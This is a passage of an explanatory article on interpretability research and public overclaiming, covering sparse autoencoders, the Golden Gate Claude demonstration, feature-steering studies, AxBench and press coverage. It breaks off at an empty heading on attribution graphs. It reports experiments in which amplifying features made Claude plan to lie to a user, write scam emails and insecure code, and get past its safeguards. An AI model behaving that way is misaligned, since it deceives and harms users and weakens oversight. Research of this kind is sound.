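# Public demonstrations and overclaiming in AI interpretability

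## What interpretability tools measure and how a result reaches the public

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model, whereas most other testing looks only at the model's inputs and outputs. Its results now reach people far outside the field. AI companies present them in blog posts, videos and demonstrations that anyone can try, journalists report them as a look into a machine's mind, and executives and lobbyists bring them to governments. Some of these people simplify the technical work fairly, while others overclaim, which means stating in public more than the evidence supports about a result's scope, accuracy, usefulness or timing. Telling the two apart requires knowing roughly what the tools measure.

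### Why a readable machine is still a black box

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does so by arithmetic on a very large store of numbers. Its developer can print every one of those numbers, and every intermediate result for any given sentence. Researchers still call the model a black box, because nobody wrote the method that the numbers carry out. Developers design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe. (Their review has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and more than a dozen other institutions.)

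One of their examples is a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The model used a strategy based on the Fourier transform, a way of rewriting quantities as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, even though they could see every number in the model all along.

Sharkey and colleagues consider a network "understood" when a researcher knows enough about its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They divide the work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

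### Activations, features and superposition

A model processes text in layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. For years, researchers studied single entries in this list, often called neurons, by looking for whatever makes each one large. They kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

The main alternative is to look for directions instead of single entries. A feature, in this sense, is a direction in the space of possible activations that responds to a recognisable concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's current strength. They call this a well-supported hypothesis and admit that they have no definition of "feature" they are confident in.

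A tiny example with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose that an activation has only three entries, (3, 5.5, 2). Suppose also that "Golden Gate Bridge" has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "fog" has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

$$5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2.5 \times (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (3,\ 4,\ 0) + (0,\ 1.5,\ 2) = (3,\ 5.5,\ 2)$$

We can now read the three numbers as "a lot of bridge, some fog". We couldn't have seen this from any single number, since the middle one combines 4 from the bridge with 1.5 from the fog. Someone still has to supply the words "bridge" and "fog" by looking at which texts make each strength go up, because the arithmetic doesn't contain them.

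The two directions also overlap slightly. If we measure how far the activation points along the bridge direction alone, we get 3 × 0.6 + 5.5 × 0.8 = 6.2, although the true strength is 5. The extra 1.2 comes from the fog. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. They explain that a network might use overlapping directions anyway because they let it store more features than it has numbers, which they call superposition. They trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were constantly active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, because features that rarely appear together rarely interfere.

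Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far this applies to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, still sets out to examine the assumptions researchers make when they recover features from a trained network.

The usual tool for that recovery is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized commercial model of their employer, Anthropic. In slightly simplified notation:

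$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt version, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ its strength (zero or more), $b$ a fixed offset and $F$ the size of the dictionary, which was about 34 million in their largest run. Training penalises both the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers don't tell the autoencoder which concepts to look for, and they have no list of the model's true features to check the result against. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on these two penalties is only a proxy for their actual goal of finding interpretable features.

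### Four findings that sound alike

"Researchers have found the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude" could report any of four results, and each needs its own experiment.

Finding a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge could mean that someone can read the concept from the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the feature's label for roughly a thousand activations, and the text matched well when the feature was strongly active. They had more trouble testing whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up, and they offer only a basic check, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages. This gap matters for claims about "detecting" something inside a model, because a detector with no false alarms can still miss cases.

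It could also mean that changing the feature changes the output. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on bugs in computer code, such as misspelled variables and division by zero. They note that this shows only that the feature responds to bugs. To test whether it also affects the output, they used feature steering, which means raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. (Anthropic let the public try a steered model, Golden Gate Claude, in May 2024.) When they forced the bug feature high, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they forced it low on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. These results are good evidence that the feature has a causal role in those prompts.

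*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that shows how much a method's results on reading and steering can differ. It compares a range of methods on both tasks, using lists of 500 concepts and two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Reading is tested as concept detection, where a score of 1 means the method always ranks text with the concept above text without it, and 0.5 is guessing. For steering, another language model judges whether the output contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The combined steering score runs from 0 to 2, and failing any one of these criteria lowers it.

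| Method in the tests by Wu and colleagues | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (a classifier trained on activations) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
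| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | does not apply |

The linear probe is nearly the best detector and close to useless for steering.

The third possible meaning, coverage, is that the tool accounts for most of what the model computes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* makes its most modest claims here. Its autoencoders rebuilt at least 65% of the variance in the activations at one layer, halfway through the model. That figure does not directly measure how much behaviour anyone can explain, though it is easy to misread as 65% of the model. Of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary, only about 12 million were active even once in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of all the features, and that finding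 the rest with current methods would take more computing power than training the model did. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review from late 2025, lists the lack of accepted measures of faithfulness, completeness and usefulness among the field's main problems. It also describes the methods as largely limited to small or simplified models, though the Claude study is a partial exception.

Last comes the claim that matters most to a regulator, that the tool finds faults better than simpler methods do. A simpler method used for comparison is a baseline, and the table shows why one needs it. A score of 0.695 sounds respectable until we learn that counting words got 0.914. The comparison is not entirely fair to sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues point out that word counting profits from quirks of their machine-written test data, and that poor automatic labels explain at least part of the autoencoders'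 weak showing. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, pressed that second point. They chose and labelled features with the help of human-tagged forum posts, and got steering scores close to those of a standard fine-tuning method, though still below prompting. (They add that prompting has a head start, since developers train these models to follow instructions.)

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values. These nearly matched properly trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that a trained autoencoder has found something real, though the result doesn't prove that trained autoencoders find nothing real.

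None of these experiments was a search for faults, however. Templeton and colleagues came closest with a prompt in which a user asks Claude to forget a word and Claude falsely claims to have done so. They noticed that a feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply, and when they increased its activation, Claude admitted that it could not forget the word and stated it. But they knew the claim was false before they examined the features. A fairer test would be an auditing game, in which investigators search for a flaw that someone else has deliberately trained into a model, some with the tool and some without.

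### From the technical paper to the policy document

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reached the public without journal review, as much interpretability work does. Templeton and colleagues published it on 21 May 2024 on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's own research site. Elhage and colleagues had published their work on toy models there two years earlier, also without journal review. Critics of interpretability work often publish preprints too, so the lack of review is not a weakness of one side alone. Still, no outsider had a chance to ask for narrower wording before the results were announced. Outsiders also could not easily repeat the study, because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary and the paper omits the model's size and the units on some of its plots.

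Anthropic accompanied the paper with a post for general readers and, for a few days, the Golden Gate demonstration. The software developer Simon Willison immediately wrote a short blog note, also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, saying that Anthropic had extracted "millions of understandable features". The paper's evidence that its features are generally interpretable came from random samples of 50 and 100 features, which did better on average than neurons. A week later, UCSF NeuroAI Lab published *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, whose author believed that the paper presents the technique as "super important to guarantee safety", but Templeton and colleagues caution against inferring too much about safety from preliminary results.

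A United Nations University (UNU) blog post gave the work a grander title, *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, and described a significant step towards "more responsible and trustworthy AI technologies". Civil servants read such summaries more readily than long technical papers, and UNU has standing in policy circles, though the post is not a policy document. Anthropic publicised later tools in the same way, including attribution graphs (diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt), which reached the press under the phrase "tracing the thoughts", and, in May 2026, natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words.

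### A test for public claims

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), describes a method, developed for a related problem, that can be used to check such statements. It advises policymakers to establish exactly what someone is claiming, then what that person tested, and then whether the two match. It distinguishes things people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence, which they can only infer. For the matching step, it lists five kinds of validity: whether the test covers the relevant cases, agrees with a trusted standard, measures what it is supposed to measure, holds up in other settings, and accounts for what happens when people act on the result.

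Salaudeen and colleagues' main example of overclaiming involves GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. A high score is evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in those sciences. Some developers have gone further and claimed "graduate-level reasoning", which the researchers find largely unsupported because the benchmark has no open-ended questions and covers only three sciences.

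The brief focuses on what models can do, but its framework extends to other claims about them and fits interpretability well enough. One such claim is that researchers have found Claude's bug detector. The researchers tested one feature on a range of coding errors and steered it in a few prompts. This supports the claim that they found "a feature that responds to many kinds of coding error and influences the output". Calling it "the" bug detector goes too far, because Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features represent errors.

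Four further checks suit this field, and the same study shows what each can turn up.

- Models and inputs covered. The researchers studied one layer of one model, and trained the autoencoders on text that included none of the human-and-assistant dialogue for which Anthropic had tuned Claude.
- Success rate. They picked the showcase features for their clear meanings, and say so. In the most striking bug demonstration the model rewrites faulty code correctly, but this depends on details of the prompt.
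- Baseline. They did not rigorously compare their features with other steering methods. In a few case studies, directions computed from the same handful of examples mostly failed where features worked.
- Consequence for safety. A feature for deception may be active because the model is reading about lies. As Templeton and colleagues put it, knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

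A statement can leave out nearly all of this and still be fair. The UCSF post, despite its problematic sentence on safety, describes the features as "a rough conceptual map of its internal states halfway through its computation". This description omits the mathematics, the dead features and the missing boroughs. But readers can tell from "rough" that the map has gaps and from "halfway" that it shows one point in the process, and nobody who reads the description literally will believe something that the paper contradicts.

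## Golden Gate Claude, May 2024

Golden Gate Claude was an altered version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic opened to the public for 24 hours, in the same week it published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Users who clicked a small Golden Gate logo on claude.ai got a chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into almost any conversation. The researchers had raised the activation of a single feature, the one for the bridge, and kept it high whatever the user asked.

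### What users saw and what Anthropic said

Anthropic's announcement gave examples of the model's responses. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. If asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge.

Users got similar responses. Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, called the model "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked for names for a pet pelican, it first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". In a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the model told the cook to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination", which it said would stay open to pedestrians.

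Anthropic also said that it had made "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. It said it had not asked the model to play a part, used a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation), or fine-tuned the model by training it further on new examples.

Anthropic was more confident that "we're beginning to understand how large language models really work" because it could find and alter features. It also believed that the work could, with further research, help make models safer, because the same techniques could change the strength of features for dangerous code, criminal activity or deception. Anthropic worded the point about safety as a hope, but the phrase about surgery describes something it had already done, so readers can compare that phrase with the method.

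### How to turn up one feature

Templeton and colleagues had trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Many of the dictionary entries never became active in the test sample.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Entries left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
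| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many live features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The researchers had to decide what to do with this remainder when they steered the model.

They decided to leave it alone. To steer with the bridge feature (entry 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary), they first split each activation $x$ into the part that the autoencoder could rebuild and the part that it couldn't. In the rebuilt part, they replaced the feature's current strength $f_k(x)$ with a fixed value $c$, which they call clamping. Then they added the remainder back and let the later layers carry on from the result. Everything except the bridge feature cancels out, so the whole operation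 comes down to

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_k(x)\big)\, d_k, \qquad c = 10\, m_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction of the bridge feature and $m_k$ is the feature's highest strength on the autoencoder's training data. The factor of 10 comes from the paper's experiment, where it made the model start to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the factor used in the public version.

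On text unrelated to the bridge, $f_k(x)$ is zero and the formula adds the full $c\,d_k$. Templeton and colleagues applied the change at every token, so it affected both how the model processed the user's question and how it wrote the reply.

The invented three-number activation from the previous section gives a sense of the size of this push. The activation was (3, 5.5, 2), and it contained the bridge direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) at a strength of 5. Suppose that the highest strength on record is 8, which makes $c$ equal to 80. Then

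$$(3,\ 5.5,\ 2) + 75 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) = (48,\ 65.5,\ 2)$$

Although nobody changed the fog feature, the activation's component along the fog direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8), rises from 4.9 to 40.9 because the two directions overlap. Directions in a real model should overlap much less than these two do, but there are millions of them, and the later layers compute from the whole activation they receive.

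Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to set features far beyond their natural range to get interesting results. They suspect that a concept normally activates several related features, so raising just one has to make up for the others. Setting a feature to around 100 times its maximum typically reduced the model to nonsense, such as repeating one token indefinitely. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum.

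### What the bridge experiment established

The researchers had labelled the feature by looking at texts on which it was active. They then forced it on in conversations where it would normally have been inactive, and the model talked about the bridge. The label correctly predicted the result of an experiment that hadn't been used to choose it, which is good evidence that the feature has a causal effect on the output. In a similar test, they raised a feature for transit infrastructure to 5 times its maximum, and the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. Users of Golden Gate Claude in effect repeated the bridge experiment with their own questions.

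The intervention was "precise" in that it altered one coefficient at one layer and left the model's weights unchanged. But most readers will take "surgical" to mean that it affected only its target, and the demonstration is evidence against that, since someone who wanted a pretzel recipe got instructions involving a bridge.

The target is also less clearly defined than the phrase "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" suggests, because the bridge isn't represented at a single spot in the model. When Claude processes the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active entry is the one Anthropic amplified. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases involving "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. How a concept is divided into entries also depends on the dictionary's size.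 Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

The paper has more direct evidence about safety than the demonstration does. When the researchers raised a feature for scam emails to 10 times its maximum, Claude wrote a message asking for $1,000,000, which it normally refused to do. When they raised a feature for insecure code to 5 times its maximum, it wrote a program containing a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. With a secrecy feature at the same level, it planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. With a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, it alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it.

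So these features also affect the output, and steering can get round a model's safeguards. But nearly all of these examples made Claude behave worse. To make a model safer, a developer would have to suppress a bad behaviour wherever it might arise and keep the model useful. The paper's closest example is the word that Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten, where raising a feature for openness and honesty got an accurate answer, though only on one prompt. Templeton and colleagues write that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", and claim only that many seem plausibly useful.

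Their small comparison with an older way of steering, which adds a multiple of the difference between average activations with and without a concept, covered seven cases. In two, for gender bias and for agreement, it worked about as well as the feature did. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature worked. This sounds like a win for features until one sees how they chose the cases: they took seven in which feature steering had already succeeded. They also concede that the older method might do as well or better with more than a handful of examples. The comparison left out prompting altogether. (Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, soon criticised the paper for stopping short of practical tests.)

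### Anthropic's own test of side effects

Five months later, Anthropic published a much more systematic study, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Researchers ran every test on each of 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions covering nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. To see whether steering damaged the model's general abilities, they used two tests of knowledge, MMLU (many subjects) and PubMedQA (medical research). They varied the steering factor between −20 and 20 and sampled ten answers to each question.

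The model's accuracy on the knowledge tests held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features.

Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, give an example of the decline. They asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while raising a feature for awareness of gender bias. With the feature set to 0, the model produced several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5, it used "she" and added that women have historically dominated nursing. At 12, it wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

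The earlier paper used the same feature and sentence, and got a very similar reply at 5 times the feature's maximum, so the two studies seem to use the same units. If they do, the paper's factor of 10 for the bridge is well outside the tolerable range. But the bridge was not one of the 29 features, so the study didn't measure how much general knowledge Claude lost when it was steered to describe itself as the bridge.

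Even within the sweet spot, steering had effects that the labels didn't predict. Moving the gender bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, but it also raised the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50% (apparently percentage points), as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%, although its label seems more relevant to them.

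Anthropic expects such surprises because researchers label a feature by the texts on which it is active, which doesn't guarantee that its effect on the output will match. The label doesn't even show the direction of the effect. A developer might well turn up "gender bias awareness" hoping to make the model less biased, and would make it more biased instead.

The study also has the best evidence for Anthropic's original hope. Raising a feature for presenting multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. The overall bias score fell by about 3%. A feature for neutrality lowered bias in all nine categories but made answers slightly less accurate.

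Anthropic called the results mixed and warned that developers might not yet be able to rely on steering to change one specific behaviour. An ordinary reader would expect more from a method described as "precise, surgical". The evidence is limited, as the study acknowledges, because it covers only 29 features out of millions, uses only multiple-choice questions, and gives noisy estimates. It is still a better guide to steering than a day of conversations with Golden Gate Claude, and Anthropic deserves credit for running the study and publishing the results.

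### Steering against a plain instruction

Anthropic might have got the same behaviour by telling Claude to keep mentioning the bridge. In its announcement, Anthropic stresses that it didn't do this, which clarifies the mechanism but leaves open which method works better.

In a first, limited comparison, Durmus and colleagues gave Claude one of five prompts describing a view on abortion, then measured its answers on abortion and on immigration, which the prompts don't mention.

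| View described in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |

The prompts moved the answers on abortion by up to 70 percentage points, more than the anti-abortion feature did. But prompting, like feature steering, also affected answers on other topics, moving those on immigration by up to 35 points. The "strongly against" prompt had less effect than the milder one. Durmus and colleagues conclude that neither method is clearly better and that the choice probably depends on the use.

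AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, gave a much clearer verdict in January 2025, though for smaller models: prompting scored more than five times as high on steering as sparse autoencoders did. The way it combines its three marks bears directly on Golden Gate Claude. Each reply gets 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($a$), for following the instruction ($b$) and for fluency ($c$), and the combined score is the harmonic mean,

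$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{c}}$$

or zero if any of the marks is zero. A fluent reply that is full of bridges but ignores the question gets marks of 2, 0 and 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0. By this standard, some of the funniest replies from Golden Gate Claude would have been failures.

The low score for sparse autoencoders is still hard to reconcile with a demonstration that worked so well. A 2025 attempt to recreate it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, offers some clues. The experiment replaced the bridge with the Eiffel Tower, using a feature from layer 15 of 32 whose highest natural strength was 4.77. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a steering strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. But steering at 8 had no obvious effect on a request for business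 ideas, and the model clearly mentioned the tower only at 11.

A systematic search found that the best steering strength was about twice the feature's natural maximum, well below the factor of 10 in the Claude experiment. At that strength, the steered Llama had an average harmonic mean of 0.44 on 400 instructions. The same model without steering scored 1.67 when a system prompt told it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. Clamping the feature worked better than adding its direction, although Wu and colleagues had found the opposite. A penalty on repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features together helped only marginally, and none of these changes was enough to match the prompt's results.

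Golden Gate Claude may have worked better because Claude 3 Sonnet is a larger model, or because the bridge feature happened to be unusually good. Outsiders can't check because they have no access to the model's activations. Either way, this evidence suggests that prompting a chatbot to be obsessed with a landmark works better than steering it with a feature.

### Feature steering as a product

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to sell the technique to software developers. Its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* came out in November 2024, less than a month after Anthropic's mixed results. It presents steering as an addition to prompting where prompts fall short, and as a replacement for much fine-tuning, under the slogan "zero data, no-code fine-tuning".

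Some of its arguments are sensible. A prompt can ask for a concise answer, but a developer can set a feature's strength anywhere on a numerical scale. Goodfire supports this with a chart of average response length at different strengths. A business with ten groups of customers could adjust a few features for each group rather than maintain ten prompts. A developer could also make steering conditional, so that a customer service agent offers a bigger discount when the model detects that the customer is angry. Goodfire acknowledges that steering can't teach a model anything it doesn't already know.

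The evidence for the word "reliable" in the title is weak. Apart from the chart, it consists of conversations with customers and a sample reply from a "Conscious Llama", a model that Goodfire had steered into discussing consciousness at length. Goodfire also lists uses that it says prompting alone can't achieve, such as sliders for communication preferences, but reports no test of prompting on any of them. The dial is an advantage, but both Anthropic's study and the Eiffel Tower experiment suggest that only a small part of its range is usable.

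In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to the post saying that it had deprecated its demonstration interface for sparse autoencoders and the API that let other companies' software use them. One of the most enthusiastic sellers of steering therefore no longer offers it in that form. Goodfire gave no reason. The deprecation doesn't show that steering failed, since companies retire products for many reasons and Goodfire has continued to publish interpretability research. Anthropic took its own steered model offline after a day and later advised evaluating such models carefully before deploying them.

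### The case for the demonstration

None of this makes Golden Gate Claude bad public communication. Anthropic labelled it "a research demonstration only", warned that the model might behave in unexpected, "even jarring", ways, and linked to the full paper, with all its caveats. It didn't present the steered model as safer, and it made its remark about safety conditional on further research.

The demonstration also let people choose their own questions. Most demonstrations of AI research, including those in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use examples that the researchers picked. For 24 hours, anyone could test whether the effect held on any topic and see the side effects for themselves. A user who asked for a recipe might not get a usable one, a side effect of steering that the phrase "precise, surgical change" left out.

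The demonstration's central lesson was correct. Researchers had found a direction in a commercial model's activations, predicted its effect from its label, and changed the model's behaviour by changing that direction. This is hard to explain to someone who has never heard of an activation, but the demonstration showed it in one or two replies. It was memorable enough for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to use it in a later essay arguing for interpretability research.

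Users could judge only the replies, however. A system prompt could have produced much the same text, so they had to rely on Anthropic's statements or the paper for what was happening inside the model. The bridge was also an unusually easy subject, because anyone can tell whether a reply is about a bridge. If a developer instead turned down a feature for deception, users could not tell as easily from the replies whether the model had become more honest.

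## "Mapping the mind" and "tracing the thoughts" in the press

Golden Gate Claude let the public try a result for themselves, but most people learn about interpretability from news reports. These are usually based on a company's post and a few interviews. The post summarizes a very long technical paper, so the wording can get stronger at every step. Two Anthropic releases show where this happened: the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet's features in May 2024, and a pair of papers in March 2025 on how features influence one another.

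### The "mind" of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues used the phrase "interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet" in their subtitle. The word "mind" came from Anthropic's post for general readers, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic opens the post by saying it has "identified how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude Sonnet". This claim goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers checked only samples of their features and often found several for nearly the same concept.

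The rest of the post is more careful. The phrase "a rough conceptual map", which the UCSF blog used a week later, is originally Anthropic's. The last paragraphs give four limits. The features are a small subset of what the model has learned, and finding the rest with the same technique would be too expensive. Knowing the features doesn't explain how the model uses them; researchers would still have to find the "circuits" that connect them. Anthropic also had not yet shown that the safety-related features could make a model safer.

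The press reported most of these limits. Despite its headline, Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) says in its first sentence only that Anthropic had mapped "portions of the 'mind'". It also quotes the researchers' admission in the paper that they had no estimate of how many features there are, "if that's even the right frame!", which is a deeper doubt than any in Anthropic's post. Axios reported the cost, but not the missing circuits or the lack of proof that the features improve safety.

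Perrigo covered the same release for Time magazine in *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, whose headline continues "A New Discovery Could Change That". The article reports that Anthropic announced a "breakthrough" towards solving the black box problem. Anthropic's post uses "significant advance" and "important milestone", so the stronger word probably came from the newsroom or an interview. But the comparison with brain scans came from Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, who told Time that the work was a sign of progress towards "what you might call an X-ray, or an MRI" of a model. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* also likens the company's methods to the MRI and EEG scans that neuroscientists use.

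Time repeated three of the four limits, leaving out the missing circuits. Its weakest passage is on safety. According to the article, the researchers found features for bias, fraud, toxic speech and manipulation, and could alter the model's behaviour by suppressing each one. In the safety examples in Anthropic's post, the researchers instead amplified a feature, and Claude wrote a scam email or flattered the user. A reader of Time could easily conclude that Anthropic had already learned to switch off bad behaviour.

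Some reports did not separate the research from the company's publicity. VentureBeat called the work "very early research" and noted that Anthropic had found millions of features where the largest models may have billions. But it also presented a line of publicity as a research finding by attributing the "first ever detailed look" inside a commercial language model to the research paper, when the sentence comes from the company's post.

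GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* cited Anthropic's blog post for a count of 10 million features, although the post says only "millions". It also wrote that the work offers hope that AI companies "will soon have much more control over their creations", and credited this view to Jacob Andreas, an MIT professor whom the New York Times had interviewed. Anthropic's post says the discovery could help make models safer "in future", not "soon".

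In its own article on the day of the release, The New York Times quoted Chris Olah, who led the research, as saying that many challenges remained, but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". His remark is fair if he meant the risk that the method might fail on a large model. Readers who think he meant the black box problem as a whole will take it as a much bigger claim.

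### Casper's predictions and the replies

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper set out what would impress him in Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, publishing ten predictions with a probability for each. When the paper appeared on 21 May, he judged that it had fulfilled three. His third prediction concerned proofs of concept for a useful kind of task, and he counted the paper's experiments on safety-relevant features towards it. They didn't count towards his sixth, which required the researchers to find and remove a harmful behaviour competitively with other methods.

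He then calculated a score. If he had given an achievement probability $p$, the paper earned $1-p$ points for managing it and lost $p$ points for not managing it. An achievement that he thought 90% likely could therefore earn only 0.1, and one that he thought 20% likely cost 0.2 when it didn't happen. Added up over all ten, with three achieved, the score comes to

$$S = 3 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = -0.74$$

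The ten probabilities must therefore add up to 3.74. Casper had expected between three and four achievements and got three. The score measures the paper against one person's expectations, and a more pessimistic forecaster would have given the same paper a positive score. One reader compared it to a company's share price, which can fall after a profitable quarter if investors had hoped for more. Casper also described the paper as "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights".

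His criticism of the research doesn't depend on the score. He argued that Anthropic kept presenting selected examples where its method worked, without comparing it with existing ways of changing a model's behaviour. He also thought the researchers overgeneralised, with statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and left out earlier work on how interpretability methods can create illusions. He added that peer review, which the paper had not gone through, normally catches such problems.

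Casper's most serious charge was that he was beginning to suspect Anthropic of "safety washing", or presenting work as a contribution to safety mainly for the sake of its reputation. He wrote that each new paper came with posts from the company and its employees announcing great progress while admitting that more remained to do. This time, he added, Anthropic seemed to have arranged the New York Times article as well, though he granted that the article discussed limitations helpfully.

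Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had never called interpretability solved. They had written that it was unclear whether their measures were "really getting at the fundamental thing we care about", and Olah had told the New York Times about the remaining challenges. The reader also thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for what others told lawmakers. Casper called these points "basically fair", but replied that when the public gets the wrong idea, one has to ask where it came from, and that researchers could reasonably write more defensively.

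Another reader replied that scaling up was a result in itself. Before the paper, people could have argued that the technique would work either worse or better on a large model, and only a company with such a model could find out. Outsiders could run many of the other tests that Casper wanted. The reader also defended eye-catching results as a way to build excitement about the field.

In a third exchange, about steering, a reader asked whether changing Claude's behaviour with features wasn't already a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had gone looking for whatever their features could do. He would have preferred them to choose a list of changes first, try to make those changes with features, and compare the results with other methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because sparse autoencoders need a great deal of computing power before anyone can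 use them.

One reader said they would lean towards Casper's side if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on testing the robustness of its approach. Anthropic made some of that progress five months later with a study of 29 features, which measured side effects and reported unflattering results. AxBench, which came from outside Anthropic, made the broad comparison with other methods, and sparse autoencoders did badly in it. Casper was therefore right that the missing baselines mattered. His suspicion about Anthropic's motives is much harder to support, because a company interested only in its reputation would have had little reason to publish the study of side effects.

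### How to build an attribution graph

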